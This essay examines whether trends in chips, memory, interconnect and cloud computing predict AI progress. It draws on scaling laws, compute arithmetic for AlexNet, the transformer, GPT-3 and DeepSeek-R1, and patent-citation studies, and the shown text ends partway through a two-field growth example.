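# What advances in chips, memory, networking and cloud computing predict about AI progress

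## What it means for AI progress to rest on earlier hardware advances

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on chips, memory, networks and data centers, most of which engineers first developed for other customers. Several well-known advances in AI came soon after this hardware became fast or cheap enough to support them. Forecasters therefore watch hardware trends, because if AI can advance only when the hardware is ready, those trends might show how fast AI will improve and perhaps what it will be able to do next.

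Even a single chatbot reply depends on many earlier hardware advances. The chatbot is a language model, a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. It produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires a processor, usually a GPU, to do multiplications and additions with the weights. GPUs descend from chips for drawing graphics, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Video-game players paid for much of their early development. The weights are stored in fast memory beside the processor. Three companies make most of that memory, and they also supply phones, cars and game consoles. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all AI chips, also makes smartphone chips. Large models do not fit on one chip, so cables and switches have to carry data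 between many chips, inside a building with its own power supply and cooling. Cloud companies built the first such buildings to host websites and business software.

AI companies have also become large enough customers to shape the hardware they depend on. Epoch AI reports that in 2025, demand for AI chips pushed up prices for makers of phones, cars and consoles. This influence makes it harder to treat hardware as an outside cause of AI progress.

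### Compute, memory and links

Compute is the amount of calculation a task uses. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, such as one addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are processors built to do many of these operations in parallel.

Models use compute in two phases, training and inference. In training, software repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for both. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because working out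 the corrections takes roughly twice as many operations as making the prediction.

Take a model with 70 billion weights. A reply of 300 tokens needs 2 × 70 billion × 300, or about 42 trillion FLOP. Training the same model on a trillion tokens needs 6 × 70 billion × 1 trillion, or about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as ten billion such replies. (The rule leaves out the cost of looking back over earlier text, which is small when the text is short.)

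The speed of a reply also depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second. For each new token, the chip has to read all the weights from memory again, along with the stored record of the conversation, as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues explain in a post for the cloud company DigitalOcean. One AMD chip they mention has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. If each weight takes up one byte, reading 70 billion of them takes about 9 milliseconds, so a single user cannot get more than about 114 tokens a second from that chip, however fast its arithmetic.

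Interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips. Grunewald and Phenicie point out in *How AI Chips Are Made* that training and running a chatbot takes thousands of AI chips, and those chips are useful together only if the interconnect carries data fast enough. Cloud computing lets a company rent thousands of chips over a network without building a data center. Any of these parts can become the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits the whole system.

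### Scaling laws

People expect more compute to produce better AI largely because of regularities called scaling laws. These concern a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a smooth curve:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute, split optimally between model size and data, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million.

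Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the scaling curve cannot continue down to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general form of the law, with a floor that no amount of compute can get below. It calls the law a local empirical model because different experimental conditions give different slopes.

The law also depends on the training method. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which reported experiments on more than 400 models, concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Researchers at DeepMind then built Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, using the same compute as their earlier 280-billion-weight model Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. A better training method can therefore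 raise the return on compute without new hardware.

### Three claims about hardware and progress

The statement that AI "depends on" hardware can mean at least three things:

1. **Necessity.** AI advances needed earlier enabling advances, meaning developments in other technologies without which they would have been impossible or far too costly.
2. **Pace.** Trends in those enabling advances predict how fast AI improves.
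3. **Direction.** Trends in those enabling advances predict which methods and abilities come next.

Necessity does not imply the other two. Radio and refrigerators both need electricity. Someone in 1900 with a perfect forecast of electricity generation for the next forty years could have ruled out electric refrigerators in homes that had no electricity, but she could not have learned from it that radio needed the vacuum tube to amplify weak signals or that a household refrigerator needed a small, reliable compressor, much less which group of engineers would succeed first, or when.

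Evidence that an AI advance needed better hardware would be a method that researchers had described long before, that failed or went untried on the machines of its day, and that worked once better machines arrived. The usual example is AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network trained on gaming GPUs. Evidence against would be a demonstration that older hardware could have done the job, as in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s with 480 specialized processors that examined 200 million positions a second. Yet *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites work concluding that a modern chess program running on one ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level. If so, Deep Blue's hardware was unnecessary in the strict sense, but nobody in 1994 had the modern program, and its developers probably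 owed some of it to years of testing on faster machines. The claim that better hardware was necessary is easier to defend if it means necessary given what people knew at the time.

The pace claim holds only if better hardware leads to more compute in use and more compute in use leads to better performance. Thompson and colleagues tested the second link in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in results. In chess, ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength, so steady gains took exponentially growing compute. These percentages may overstate the effect of computing power, though. Chess programs and computers both improved year after year, which makes it hard to separate their contributions statistically.

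Better hardware explains only part of the growth in compute. Thompson and colleagues found that designers had paid to expand their computing power faster than the underlying hardware improved. A forecast based only on the price and speed of chips would have underestimated how much compute the designers' systems later used.

The fairest test of the pace claim is to use compute to predict the performance of models that do not yet exist. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did something close to this with openly available models and six benchmarks, or standard tests. Using models from one period, they estimated the score that 98% of models would not exceed at each level of training compute. On four benchmarks, the estimate held to within two percentage points for models from the next period. On advanced mathematics,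 newer models repeatedly beat it, because models trained with the same compute had become more capable. These checks covered only about three months ahead, and knowing the compute improved the estimates modestly. Across all six benchmarks, the compute-based estimates were off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for estimates that ignored compute. These results give some support to the pace claim over short periods but leave open whether it holds over five or ten years. Long periods in which abilities rose while compute did not, or compute rose while abilities did not, would be strong evidence against it.

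Evidence for the direction claim would have to be a forecast, based on hardware trends, that named a method or an ability in advance. The record of scaling laws is mixed here. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the smooth fall in loss with abrupt changes in particular skills. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion 80%. Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have expected the largest one to fail. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any given day.

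Some of these jumps may come from the scoring. If a three-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, raising the accuracy on each digit from 50% to 90% raises the score from about 13% to 73%. There is also evidence that scores on familiar tests follow compute quite well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a simple formula to twelve benchmarks and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more training compute, with an average error of about two percentage points.

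That is a good result, but it tells us less about the direction of progress than it might seem to. To reduce noise, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that already scored at least five points above chance. The formula can therefore be used to predict how much better a larger model will do at something smaller models can already do a little, but not how it will do at a skill that smaller models lack or that nobody has thought to test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of performance on particular tasks as a challenge. All of this work also concerns abilities rather than methods. Scaling laws take the method as given, so they cannot show whether hardware predicts methods.

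### New ideas and money as rival explanations

Hardware is one of several possible drivers of AI progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as the inputs to progress, and adds that algorithmic advances can bring qualitatively new capabilities. If so, some new abilities will come from new methods run on chips that people already own.

If ideas drive AI progress, performance should rise even at a fixed level of compute. Progress should also be uneven, since discoveries come at irregular intervals, and it should continue for a while if chips stopped improving. There is evidence for this view. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimates that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability about tenfold each year, with a wide 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He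 also observes that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by hardware alone.

If money drives AI progress, progress should slow when investors withdraw, even if chips keep improving, and speed up when they invest heavily, even if a dollar buys no more computing than before. Something like the second case happened after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows new AI computing capacity surging in 2023, while chip performance per dollar was nearly flat. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown roughly 1.5-fold a year since 2023, and higher spending accounts for most of the difference. The pace claim could even be true for the wrong reason, because if the same investors pay for chips and researchers, chip sales will track AI progress whether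 or not the chips cause it.

These explanations are hard to separate because an idea can be worth more on better hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Ho reports that the Transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM for the same performance in small experiments, and 26 times less in experiments thirty times larger. Even the larger experiments were tiny compared with commercial models, so it is uncertain how far the advantage keeps growing. But if it does grow with scale, a researcher with only small computers would have seen a useful improvement and missed most of its value, and we can't cleanly divide the credit between the design and the hardware.

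## The earlier advances behind four AI breakthroughs

AlexNet, the transformer, GPT-3 and the recent reasoning models are useful tests of whether AI breakthroughs depend on earlier hardware advances, because a paper describes the equipment used for each. We can use these papers to date the equipment and work out whether older machines could have done the same training. In some of the four cases they could have, at least in theory.

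### AlexNet (2012)

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters whose weights it learns. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such a network to read handwritten digits in 1989, long before AlexNet. They used backpropagation, which traces errors back through a network to correct its weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had popularized the method in 1986.

What changed by 2012 was mostly scale. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a network with 60 million weights that learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs. Going through the photographs about 90 times took five to six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that Nvidia had launched in 2010. In that year's ImageNet contest, their entry failed to put the right label among its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the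 runner-up. (The entry averaged seven networks, so five to six days understates the work behind it. A single network had an error of 18.2%, though, and would still have won easily.)

Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network. Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of it on each card and let the two cards exchange data only at certain layers, which was practical because they could read each other's memory directly. Krizhevsky wrote the software on top of CUDA, Nvidia's 2007 system for programming GPUs for tasks other than graphics. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that researchers first presented in 2009. They had gathered its images from the web and paid people to label them through Mechanical Turk, an online labor market that Amazon opened in 2005.

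The last ingredient to arrive was dropout, a training technique that Hinton's group published in July 2012. It randomly switches off half the neurons in a layer during training so that the network does not just memorize its examples. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported substantial overfitting without it. They also replaced the usual formula for a neuron's output with a simpler one, max(0, x), and a small test network then learned six times faster. If chips double in speed every two years, that speedup equals about five years of hardware progress. Kunihiko Fukushima had used the same function in 1969, so this gain did not depend on any new chip.

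GPUs had also been available to neural network researchers for years before AlexNet. The *'AI hardware' directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, lists a 2004 paper on running neural networks on GPUs. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported training a network with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. Dan Cireșan and colleagues set a record on handwritten digits in 2010 using plain backpropagation and a GPU, and in 2011 their convolutional networks won a contest in recognizing traffic signs. None of these results had the effect of AlexNet, most likely because Raina's network learned without labels and Cireșan's worked on small, specialized image sets, whereas ImageNet had a thousand categories and a public contest in which AlexNet clearly beat other methods. This evidence suggests that GPUs helped make AlexNet possible, but someone watching GPUs alone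 would have expected the breakthrough two or three years too early.

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that AlexNet's results could improve simply with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Errors did fall quickly, and ResNet won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.6%. By the count in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, training one large ResNet took about twenty times AlexNet's compute. But ResNet also depended on a new method, shortcut connections between distant layers, which the forecast didn't mention and nobody could have predicted from chip trends.

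### Could a 2005 computer have trained AlexNet?

OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first multiplies 1.2 million images by 90 passes and about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, then by two because each step is two operations, and by three to include computing the corrections to the network. The second multiplies the two cards' rated speed (1.58 trillion FLOP per second each) by five and a half days and assumes they achieved a third of that speed. Both give roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

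The 3.7 GHz Pentium 4, a fast desktop processor in 2005, had a theoretical peak of 14.8 billion FLOP per second. OpenAI assumes that ordinary processors achieve 17% of their peak in this kind of work, which would be about 2.5 billion FLOP per second for the Pentium 4.

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 2.5 × 10⁹ = 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 6.3 years

The two GPUs were therefore some 400 times faster. Even at its theoretical peak, the Pentium would have needed 13 months.

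A laboratory in 2005 could have bought more than one computer, so this is weaker evidence for necessity than it looks. A hundred such machines would have needed 23 days for the arithmetic if they divided it perfectly. They would also have had to combine their corrections after every batch of 128 images, about 840,000 times. The corrections for 60 million weights fill 240 megabytes, which would have taken about two seconds to cross the gigabit network links of the time, so communication would have added at least another 19 days. Training would have been slow, taking more than six weeks in practice, but a well-funded group might still have managed it.

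Graphics cards of the period count even more against the necessity claim. *Multiple Cores, Multiple Pipes, Multiple Threads*, a presentation at the chip-design conference Hot Chips, reports that one test program ran at 165 billion FLOP per second on a GeForce 7800 GTX, a card from 2005. The arithmetic for AlexNet would take five weeks at that speed, and three and a half months at a third of it. The obstacles were memory, software and data. The standard card had 256 megabytes of memory, which AlexNet's weights alone would nearly have filled. Without CUDA, programmers also had to express their calculations as drawing operations, and nobody had yet assembled ImageNet.

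Better methods would also have shortened the job. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that by 2020 researchers could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. If those savings carried over fully to an old processor, the single Pentium would have finished in under eight weeks. But people found these methods, like those in the modern chess program run on a 1994 computer, by running many experiments on much faster machines.

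The GPUs' contribution is probably better understood as making repeated experiments practical. Krizhevsky and colleagues removed individual layers and retrained the network to see whether depth mattered. Each attempt takes a week on two GPUs but would take six years on the Pentium, too long for a researcher to discover much. Before 2010, someone willing to pay could have done a single training run, but the dozens of failed or exploratory runs that normally come before a successful one were far less affordable.

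### The transformer (2017)

The transformer's main component, attention, lets a model weigh every word in a passage when it interprets any one of them. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to an older kind of translation network in 2014. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues kept attention but dropped the older network. The new model suited GPUs because it could process all the words of a training sentence at once.

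The larger model in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100s, chips from 2016 with 16 gigabytes of memory each. All eight sat in one machine, so the work required no special network between computers. The software was TensorFlow, which Google had released in 2015. The data were standard collections of translated sentences used in a 2014 translation contest, including 4.5 million English-German pairs.

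This was a modest amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* estimates it at about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, fourteen times as much as AlexNet used. Eight GTX 580s, the type of card used to train AlexNet, would have done that in about three weeks at a third of their rated speed. Vaswani and colleagues gave a figure roughly three times higher, based on chip speed and training time, which would mean about nine weeks. In training, the larger model's 213 million weights need about 3.4 gigabytes of memory once the corrections and running averages are included, slightly more than one card held. The paper's smaller model, with 65 million weights, would have fit.

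So the chips of 2010 could have trained a transformer, seven years before anyone described one. The missing pieces were largely other ideas. Besides attention, the transformer used ResNet's shortcut connections, from 2015, and a training procedure called Adam, from 2014. It appeared less than two years after ResNet, the latest of these ideas.

Hardware may still have contributed indirectly. OpenAI notes that before 2014 few groups had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs, and most results used between one and eight. Researchers without that infrastructure had little reason to look for designs that use many chips well. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of the designs researchers did not look for.

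### GPT-3 (2020)

GPT-3 is a transformer that OpenAI trained to predict the next token of text. Neural networks had been doing this for a long time. Bengio and colleagues trained one in 2003 on about 14 million words, which took forty processors three weeks. OpenAI trained the first GPT on books in 2018, and GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, in 2019.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with much the same design as its predecessor but more than a hundred times as many weights, 175 billion. It was trained on 300 billion tokens. Most came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and the rest from books, Wikipedia and other web text. At six operations per weight per token, training comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, about 45,000 times as much as for the 2017 transformer.

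At that size, the network between chips matters as much as the chips. OpenAI used Nvidia V100s, which came out in 2017 with 16 gigabytes of memory and were later sold with 32. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each, so even the bigger V100 could hold less than a tenth of the model. OpenAI split the layers and the calculations inside them across many GPUs, in a cluster that Microsoft had built with fast links. Published methods for splitting models this way date from 2018 and 2019. Patterson and colleagues later estimated that the training took about 15 days on 10,000 V100s.

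Of the four breakthroughs, GPT-3 most plausibly depended on infrastructure that others built. But whether it was impossible before 2017 depends on the assumed budget. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, calculated that the largest training run GTX 580s could have supported in three months was 10²⁶ FLOP, which they describe as enough for a model as big as GPT-4. It would have taken 16 million cards, costing around $5 billion. GPT-3 needs about a three-hundredth of that compute, so in proportion about 50,000 cards, costing about $15 million in total, would have been enough.

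These numbers are optimistic. The simulator assumes ideal conditions and more than 80% of peak speed, Erdil and Besiroglu guessed some of the network delays, and the price covers only the cards. Sixteen million GTX 580s would also have drawn nearly 4 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear reactors. Even so, if the smaller figure is correct to within a factor of ten, a large company could have afforded GPT-3's compute in 2012.

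No company would have tried, because nobody had the transformer and hardly anybody believed that size alone would improve models enough to be worthwhile. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) cites Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, as saying that until around 2010 the common view was that bigger models would bring diminishing returns. By 2020 OpenAI had better evidence, because GPT-2 had worked and Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws that January. Cheaper chips lowered the cost of training a large model, and the scaling laws made the investment look reasonable.

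### Reasoning models and agents (2024 to 2026)

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, often using thousands of tokens. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but did not disclose its hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed much more about DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1. In this method, a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The basic technique for neural networks dates from 1992, and prompting language models to work step by step became popular in 2022. DeepSeek took an existing language model, V3, gave it problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers. This training raised an early version's accuracy on a 2024 American high-school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%.

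This stage accounted for little of the GPU time behind R1. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 GPU-hours for it, against 2.8 million for V3, the model R1 started from. The GPUs were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with 80 gigabytes of memory, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3. By the six-operations rule, V3 took about ten times the training compute of GPT-3.

Another DeepSeek experiment suggests that the strong starting point was important. When DeepSeek applied similar reinforcement learning to a smaller model with 32 billion weights, it scored only 47% on the same contest. When DeepSeek instead trained that model to imitate R1's solutions, it scored 72.6%. The smaller model could learn the skill, but did not discover it by trial and error in the time DeepSeek gave it. If that generalizes, reinforcement learning on reasoning first needed better language models,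 and depended on hardware only indirectly, through those models.

Agents are models that repeatedly run a command or open a web page, read the result and decide what to do next. This loop is easy to program. AutoGPT put GPT-4 into one in March 2023, and users found that it often repeated itself or lost track of the task. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models on multi-step tasks, especially in programming, where automated tests can score the results. This training requires large numbers of isolated environments where the model can practice. The software that creates them with little computing overhead, such as Docker (2013), and the clouds that host them came from companies serving websites. Long tasks also use a lot of a chip's memory, because the model must keep a record of everything it has read.

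| | AlexNet | Transformer | GPT-3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 GTX 580s (2010) | 8 P100s (2016) | V100s (2017) | H800s (2023) |
| Memory per chip | 3 GB | 16 GB | 16 or 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Network | Two cards in one computer | One machine | Microsoft cluster | Cluster of 2,048 GPUs |
| Software | CUDA (2007) | TensorFlow (2015) | Model splitting (2018–2019) | Model splitting; automatic answer checking |
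| Data | ImageNet (2009) | Translated sentences (2014) | Web text (mostly 2016–2019) | Web text; checkable problems |
| Core idea | Convolutional network with backpropagation (1989) | Attention (2014) | Neural next-word prediction (2003) | Reinforcement learning (1992); step-by-step prompting (2022) |
| Wait | 23 years | 3 years | 17 years | 33 years; 3 years |

The bottom row is less certain than it looks because the length of each wait depends on what counts as the core idea. The wait for GPT-3 was 17 years if the core idea is predicting words with a neural network, but two years if it is the first GPT. The old ideas were also in use during the wait. For example, banks were using convolutional networks to read checks by the late 1990s.

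Some ideas barely needed to wait for hardware. OpenAI lists several influential results that used very little compute, though it warns that its estimates are rough. The one that used the least is the variational autoencoder of December 2013, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its data. Training it took less than about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of AlexNet's total. The Pentium from 2005 could have done that in a little over two days, and could have repeated it many times in a year. Hardware advances were therefore not necessary for this result, at least not those from the eight years before it.

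### Computing power in five other fields

Case histories do not measure how much hardware contributed, but Thompson and colleagues tried to do so for chess and four other fields. For each field, they recorded the performance and computing power of past systems and fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power. They measured how much computing power explains by the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

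| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36°F | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

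The quality of the data varies a lot. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues went through around 200 papers but could extract computing power figures from only five. For oil, they planned to study four companies but dropped two for lack of data and Chevron because its records looked unreliable, which left only BP. For chess, they measured computing power in positions examined per second, which also rises when a programmer writes faster code, so software may account for some of the 88%.

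Thompson and colleagues answer the objection that computers and programs simply improved over the same years by pointing out that engineers in these fields test the effect of computing power directly. The American weather agency NOAA, for instance, can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one and see whether it gets better, and it uses such tests to justify buying new machines. These tests are good evidence that computing power improves forecasts, but weaker evidence for the percentages, because they don't show how much of fifty years of improvement would have happened on the old computers with new methods. Thompson and colleagues say that their percentages implicitly include the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power.

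In Go, the effects of better methods and more computing power are hard to separate. In 2006 a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, made Go programs much stronger. Two years later MoGo's developers adapted their program to the method and moved it to supercomputers. On a chart, computing power and playing strength rise together, but the new method made the supercomputers worth using. That may be part of why computing power explains only about half of the variation in playing strength.

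### What tracing backwards leaves out

Researchers traced breakthroughs back to their origins long before anyone did it for AI, and their conflicting results are a reason for caution. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapons systems and identified about 700 research events that had contributed to them. Of these, 9% were scientific research rather than technology development, and 0.3% were basic science with no application in view. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic science, then sponsored the TRACES study (1968). TRACES followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the videotape recorder, and found that about 70% of the key events were research with no practical mission.

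Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the two studies looked. Hindsight mostly stopped at 1945, while TRACES went back half a century or more. AlexNet can be made to give either answer in the same way. A history that starts in 2007 is mainly about CUDA, gaming cards and ImageNet, and one that starts in 1980 is mainly about backpropagation and convolutional networks. (It may also matter that each sponsor got the result that suited it.)

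Comroe and Dripps (1976) tried to be more systematic. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine, then selected 529 key articles behind those advances. 41% of the articles reported research that had no clinical aim at the time. Comroe and Dripps still had to judge which articles were key. When Grant, Green and Mason tried to redo the study in 2003, they concluded it was not repeatable.

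The main difficulty for a forecaster is that all three studies began with successes, and more careful judging would not fix this. If ten AI breakthroughs each followed a different hardware advance, the share of advances that led to a breakthrough could be 100% or 1%, depending on whether the industry had made ten advances or a thousand. A history of the ten breakthroughs would not show which share was correct.

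Some advances in hardware led to little progress in AI. In the 1980s several companies sold Lisp machines, computers built for the programming language that most AI researchers then used, and the market collapsed within the decade. The US defense research agency DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a program meant to produce machine intelligence, partly through new chips and parallel computers. Thinking Machines, one of the companies it supported, built computers with up to 65,536 simple processors and went bankrupt in 1994. Anyone in 1985 who expected AI to advance soon because its hardware was improving would have been badly wrong, and a history that begins with AlexNet would leave out these cases.

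The same bias affects these four cases, which are famous because they worked, and probably the five fields too, because Thompson and colleagues chose areas where people had already found it worthwhile to buy large computers. Arithmetic like the 2005 calculation can help show whether a breakthrough needed better hardware. But testing whether hardware predicts breakthroughs would require listing hardware advances as they appeared, before anyone knew their uses, and counting how many led to breakthroughs.

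## Do advances in one technology predict advances in those that build on it?

Patent offices record inventions before anyone knows which will matter, so patent records avoid the bias of starting from famous successes. Economists have used millions of patents to check whether a burst of invention in one field comes before a burst in the fields that build on it. They call the field that supplies knowledge or parts "upstream" and the field that uses them "downstream", so chips are upstream of AI.

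### Inventions made from earlier inventions

The economist W. Brian Arthur (2009) argues in *Does Technology Evolve?* that new technologies are mostly combinations of existing ones, though engineers occasionally find a use for a newly discovered natural phenomenon. Most inventions serve only their own purpose, but a few become building blocks for others. Progress in an existing technology may therefore reveal little about what will replace it. For example, Arthur notes in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* that the jet engine did not come from gradual changes to the piston engine.

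Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, tested the idea in a simulation. The technologies were logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1. The program started with one elementary circuit and a list of useful functions, such as adding two binary numbers of a given length. At each step, it randomly wired together up to a dozen existing circuits. It kept the result as a building block if it came closer to a listed function than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer components.

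When the list included only functions that help with addition, the program took at most 64,000 steps to produce a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. A circuit with that many inputs and outputs could behave in more than 10^177,554 different ways, so a random search would almost certainly never have found the right one. The program found it by building on simpler circuits. An important one was the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list, the program failed to find even a two-digit adder in a million steps.

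This result supports the necessity claim, but the intermediate steps also had to be useful before the program could build on them, because it kept a circuit only if it helped with something on the list. GPUs meet this condition, since people bought them for video games long before they bought them for AI. But the order of steps was less fixed than the failed run suggests. With the full adder on the list, the program sometimes found the two-digit adder first, because unfinished attempts at a full adder were useful for both.

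The simulation gives less reason to think that timing and direction can be predicted. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur describes long stretches in which little happened. Then a full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, and larger adders would follow fairly quickly. An observer who saw the full adder could have expected the larger ones, but would have had little warning of the full adder. The order of invention also differed between runs, and later circuits used whichever parts had come first.

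Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs in advance, and most of the complicated functions on it repeat simple patterns. When they substituted random functions, the program often failed. Real engineers have no such list and rarely combine parts at random. The simulation therefore shows that combining parts can produce complicated technology, but we need data from real industries to tell whether upstream advances predict downstream ones.

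### Upstream patents as a predictor

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, analyzed 1.8 million US patents that inventors applied for between 1975 and 2004. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on. From citations before 1995, Acemoglu and colleagues worked out how heavily each of 36 fields drew on every other field, and after how many years. They then predicted each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004:

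expected patents = sum, over all other fields and the previous ten years, of (upstream patents that year × citation rate at that age)

Suppose that 100 semiconductor patents typically attract five citations from computing seven years later. Then 1,000 semiconductor patents from 1990 would add 50 to the expected figure for computing in 1997. Acemoglu and colleagues excluded each field's citations to itself, which are the majority of citations, because a common cause, such as government funding, may drive both the field's past and future growth.

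The expected figures explained 55% of the variation in actual patenting, but much of that may be because big fields tend to stay big. If one field produces 10,000 patents a year and another 500, almost any sensible method will correctly predict which will be larger in ten years.

To remove this effect, Acemoglu and colleagues compared each field with its own average and took out the ups and downs common to all fields. This tests whether a field patents more than usual when patenting in its upstream fields has been unusually high. The share explained falls to 14%. This figure is more relevant to the claim about pace, because someone watching chips wants to know whether AI will speed up or slow down, not whether it will remain a large field.

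Upstream activity still had a substantial effect on average, although most of a field's ups and downs had other causes. When a field's expected patenting was 10% higher than normal, its actual patenting was about 8.5% higher. When Acemoglu and colleagues used 353 narrower classes instead of 36 fields, the same 10% difference went with only 3% to 4% more patents.

Patenting rates in coatings and X-ray technology, for example, were similar from 1975 to 1984. About a quarter of the outside citations in coatings patents were to one upstream field, miscellaneous chemicals, and about the same share in X-ray patents were to electrical measurement. Patenting then grew much faster in miscellaneous chemicals than in electrical measurement, and after 1995 it grew twice as much in coatings as in X-ray technology.

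Acemoglu and colleagues found that activity in upstream fields predicted patenting better than activity in downstream fields. If linked fields rose together because of customer demand or a general boom, the two should predict patenting about equally well. The finding therefore makes a general boom a less likely explanation, although a boom that reached upstream fields first would produce the same pattern.

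The study's results also held when any single field was dropped, but not when all the computer and communication fields were. This makes the link relevant to AI, whose hardware comes from those fields. But the years from 1995 to 2004 included the internet boom and the crash that followed, so the study may largely describe one unusual episode in computing.

Neither percentage measures the accuracy of a true forecast, since Acemoglu and colleagues fitted the relationship to the same years they were explaining.

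### Forecasting growth from linked fields

In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) tried to predict changes in patenting, which are harder to predict than its level because they are much less regular. They used data on nearly 10 million US patents in about 650 fields and checked their predictions against later years.

In their model, new knowledge in a field depends on research effort and on existing knowledge, both in that field and in the fields it cites. Once growth rates have settled down, the model reduces to this equation:

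gᵢ = αλᵢ + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼgⱼ

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of knowledge in field i, and λᵢ is the growth rate of its research effort. Wᵢⱼ is the share of field i's citations that go to field j, which can be field i itself. α measures how much research effort contributes, and β measures how strongly growth in the cited fields carries over.

Pichler and colleagues give an example with two technologies. Research effort grows at 2% a year in the first and 5% in the second. Both α and β are 0.5, and each technology draws equally on itself and the other:

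g₁ = 0.5 × 2% + 0.25 × (g₁ + g₂)

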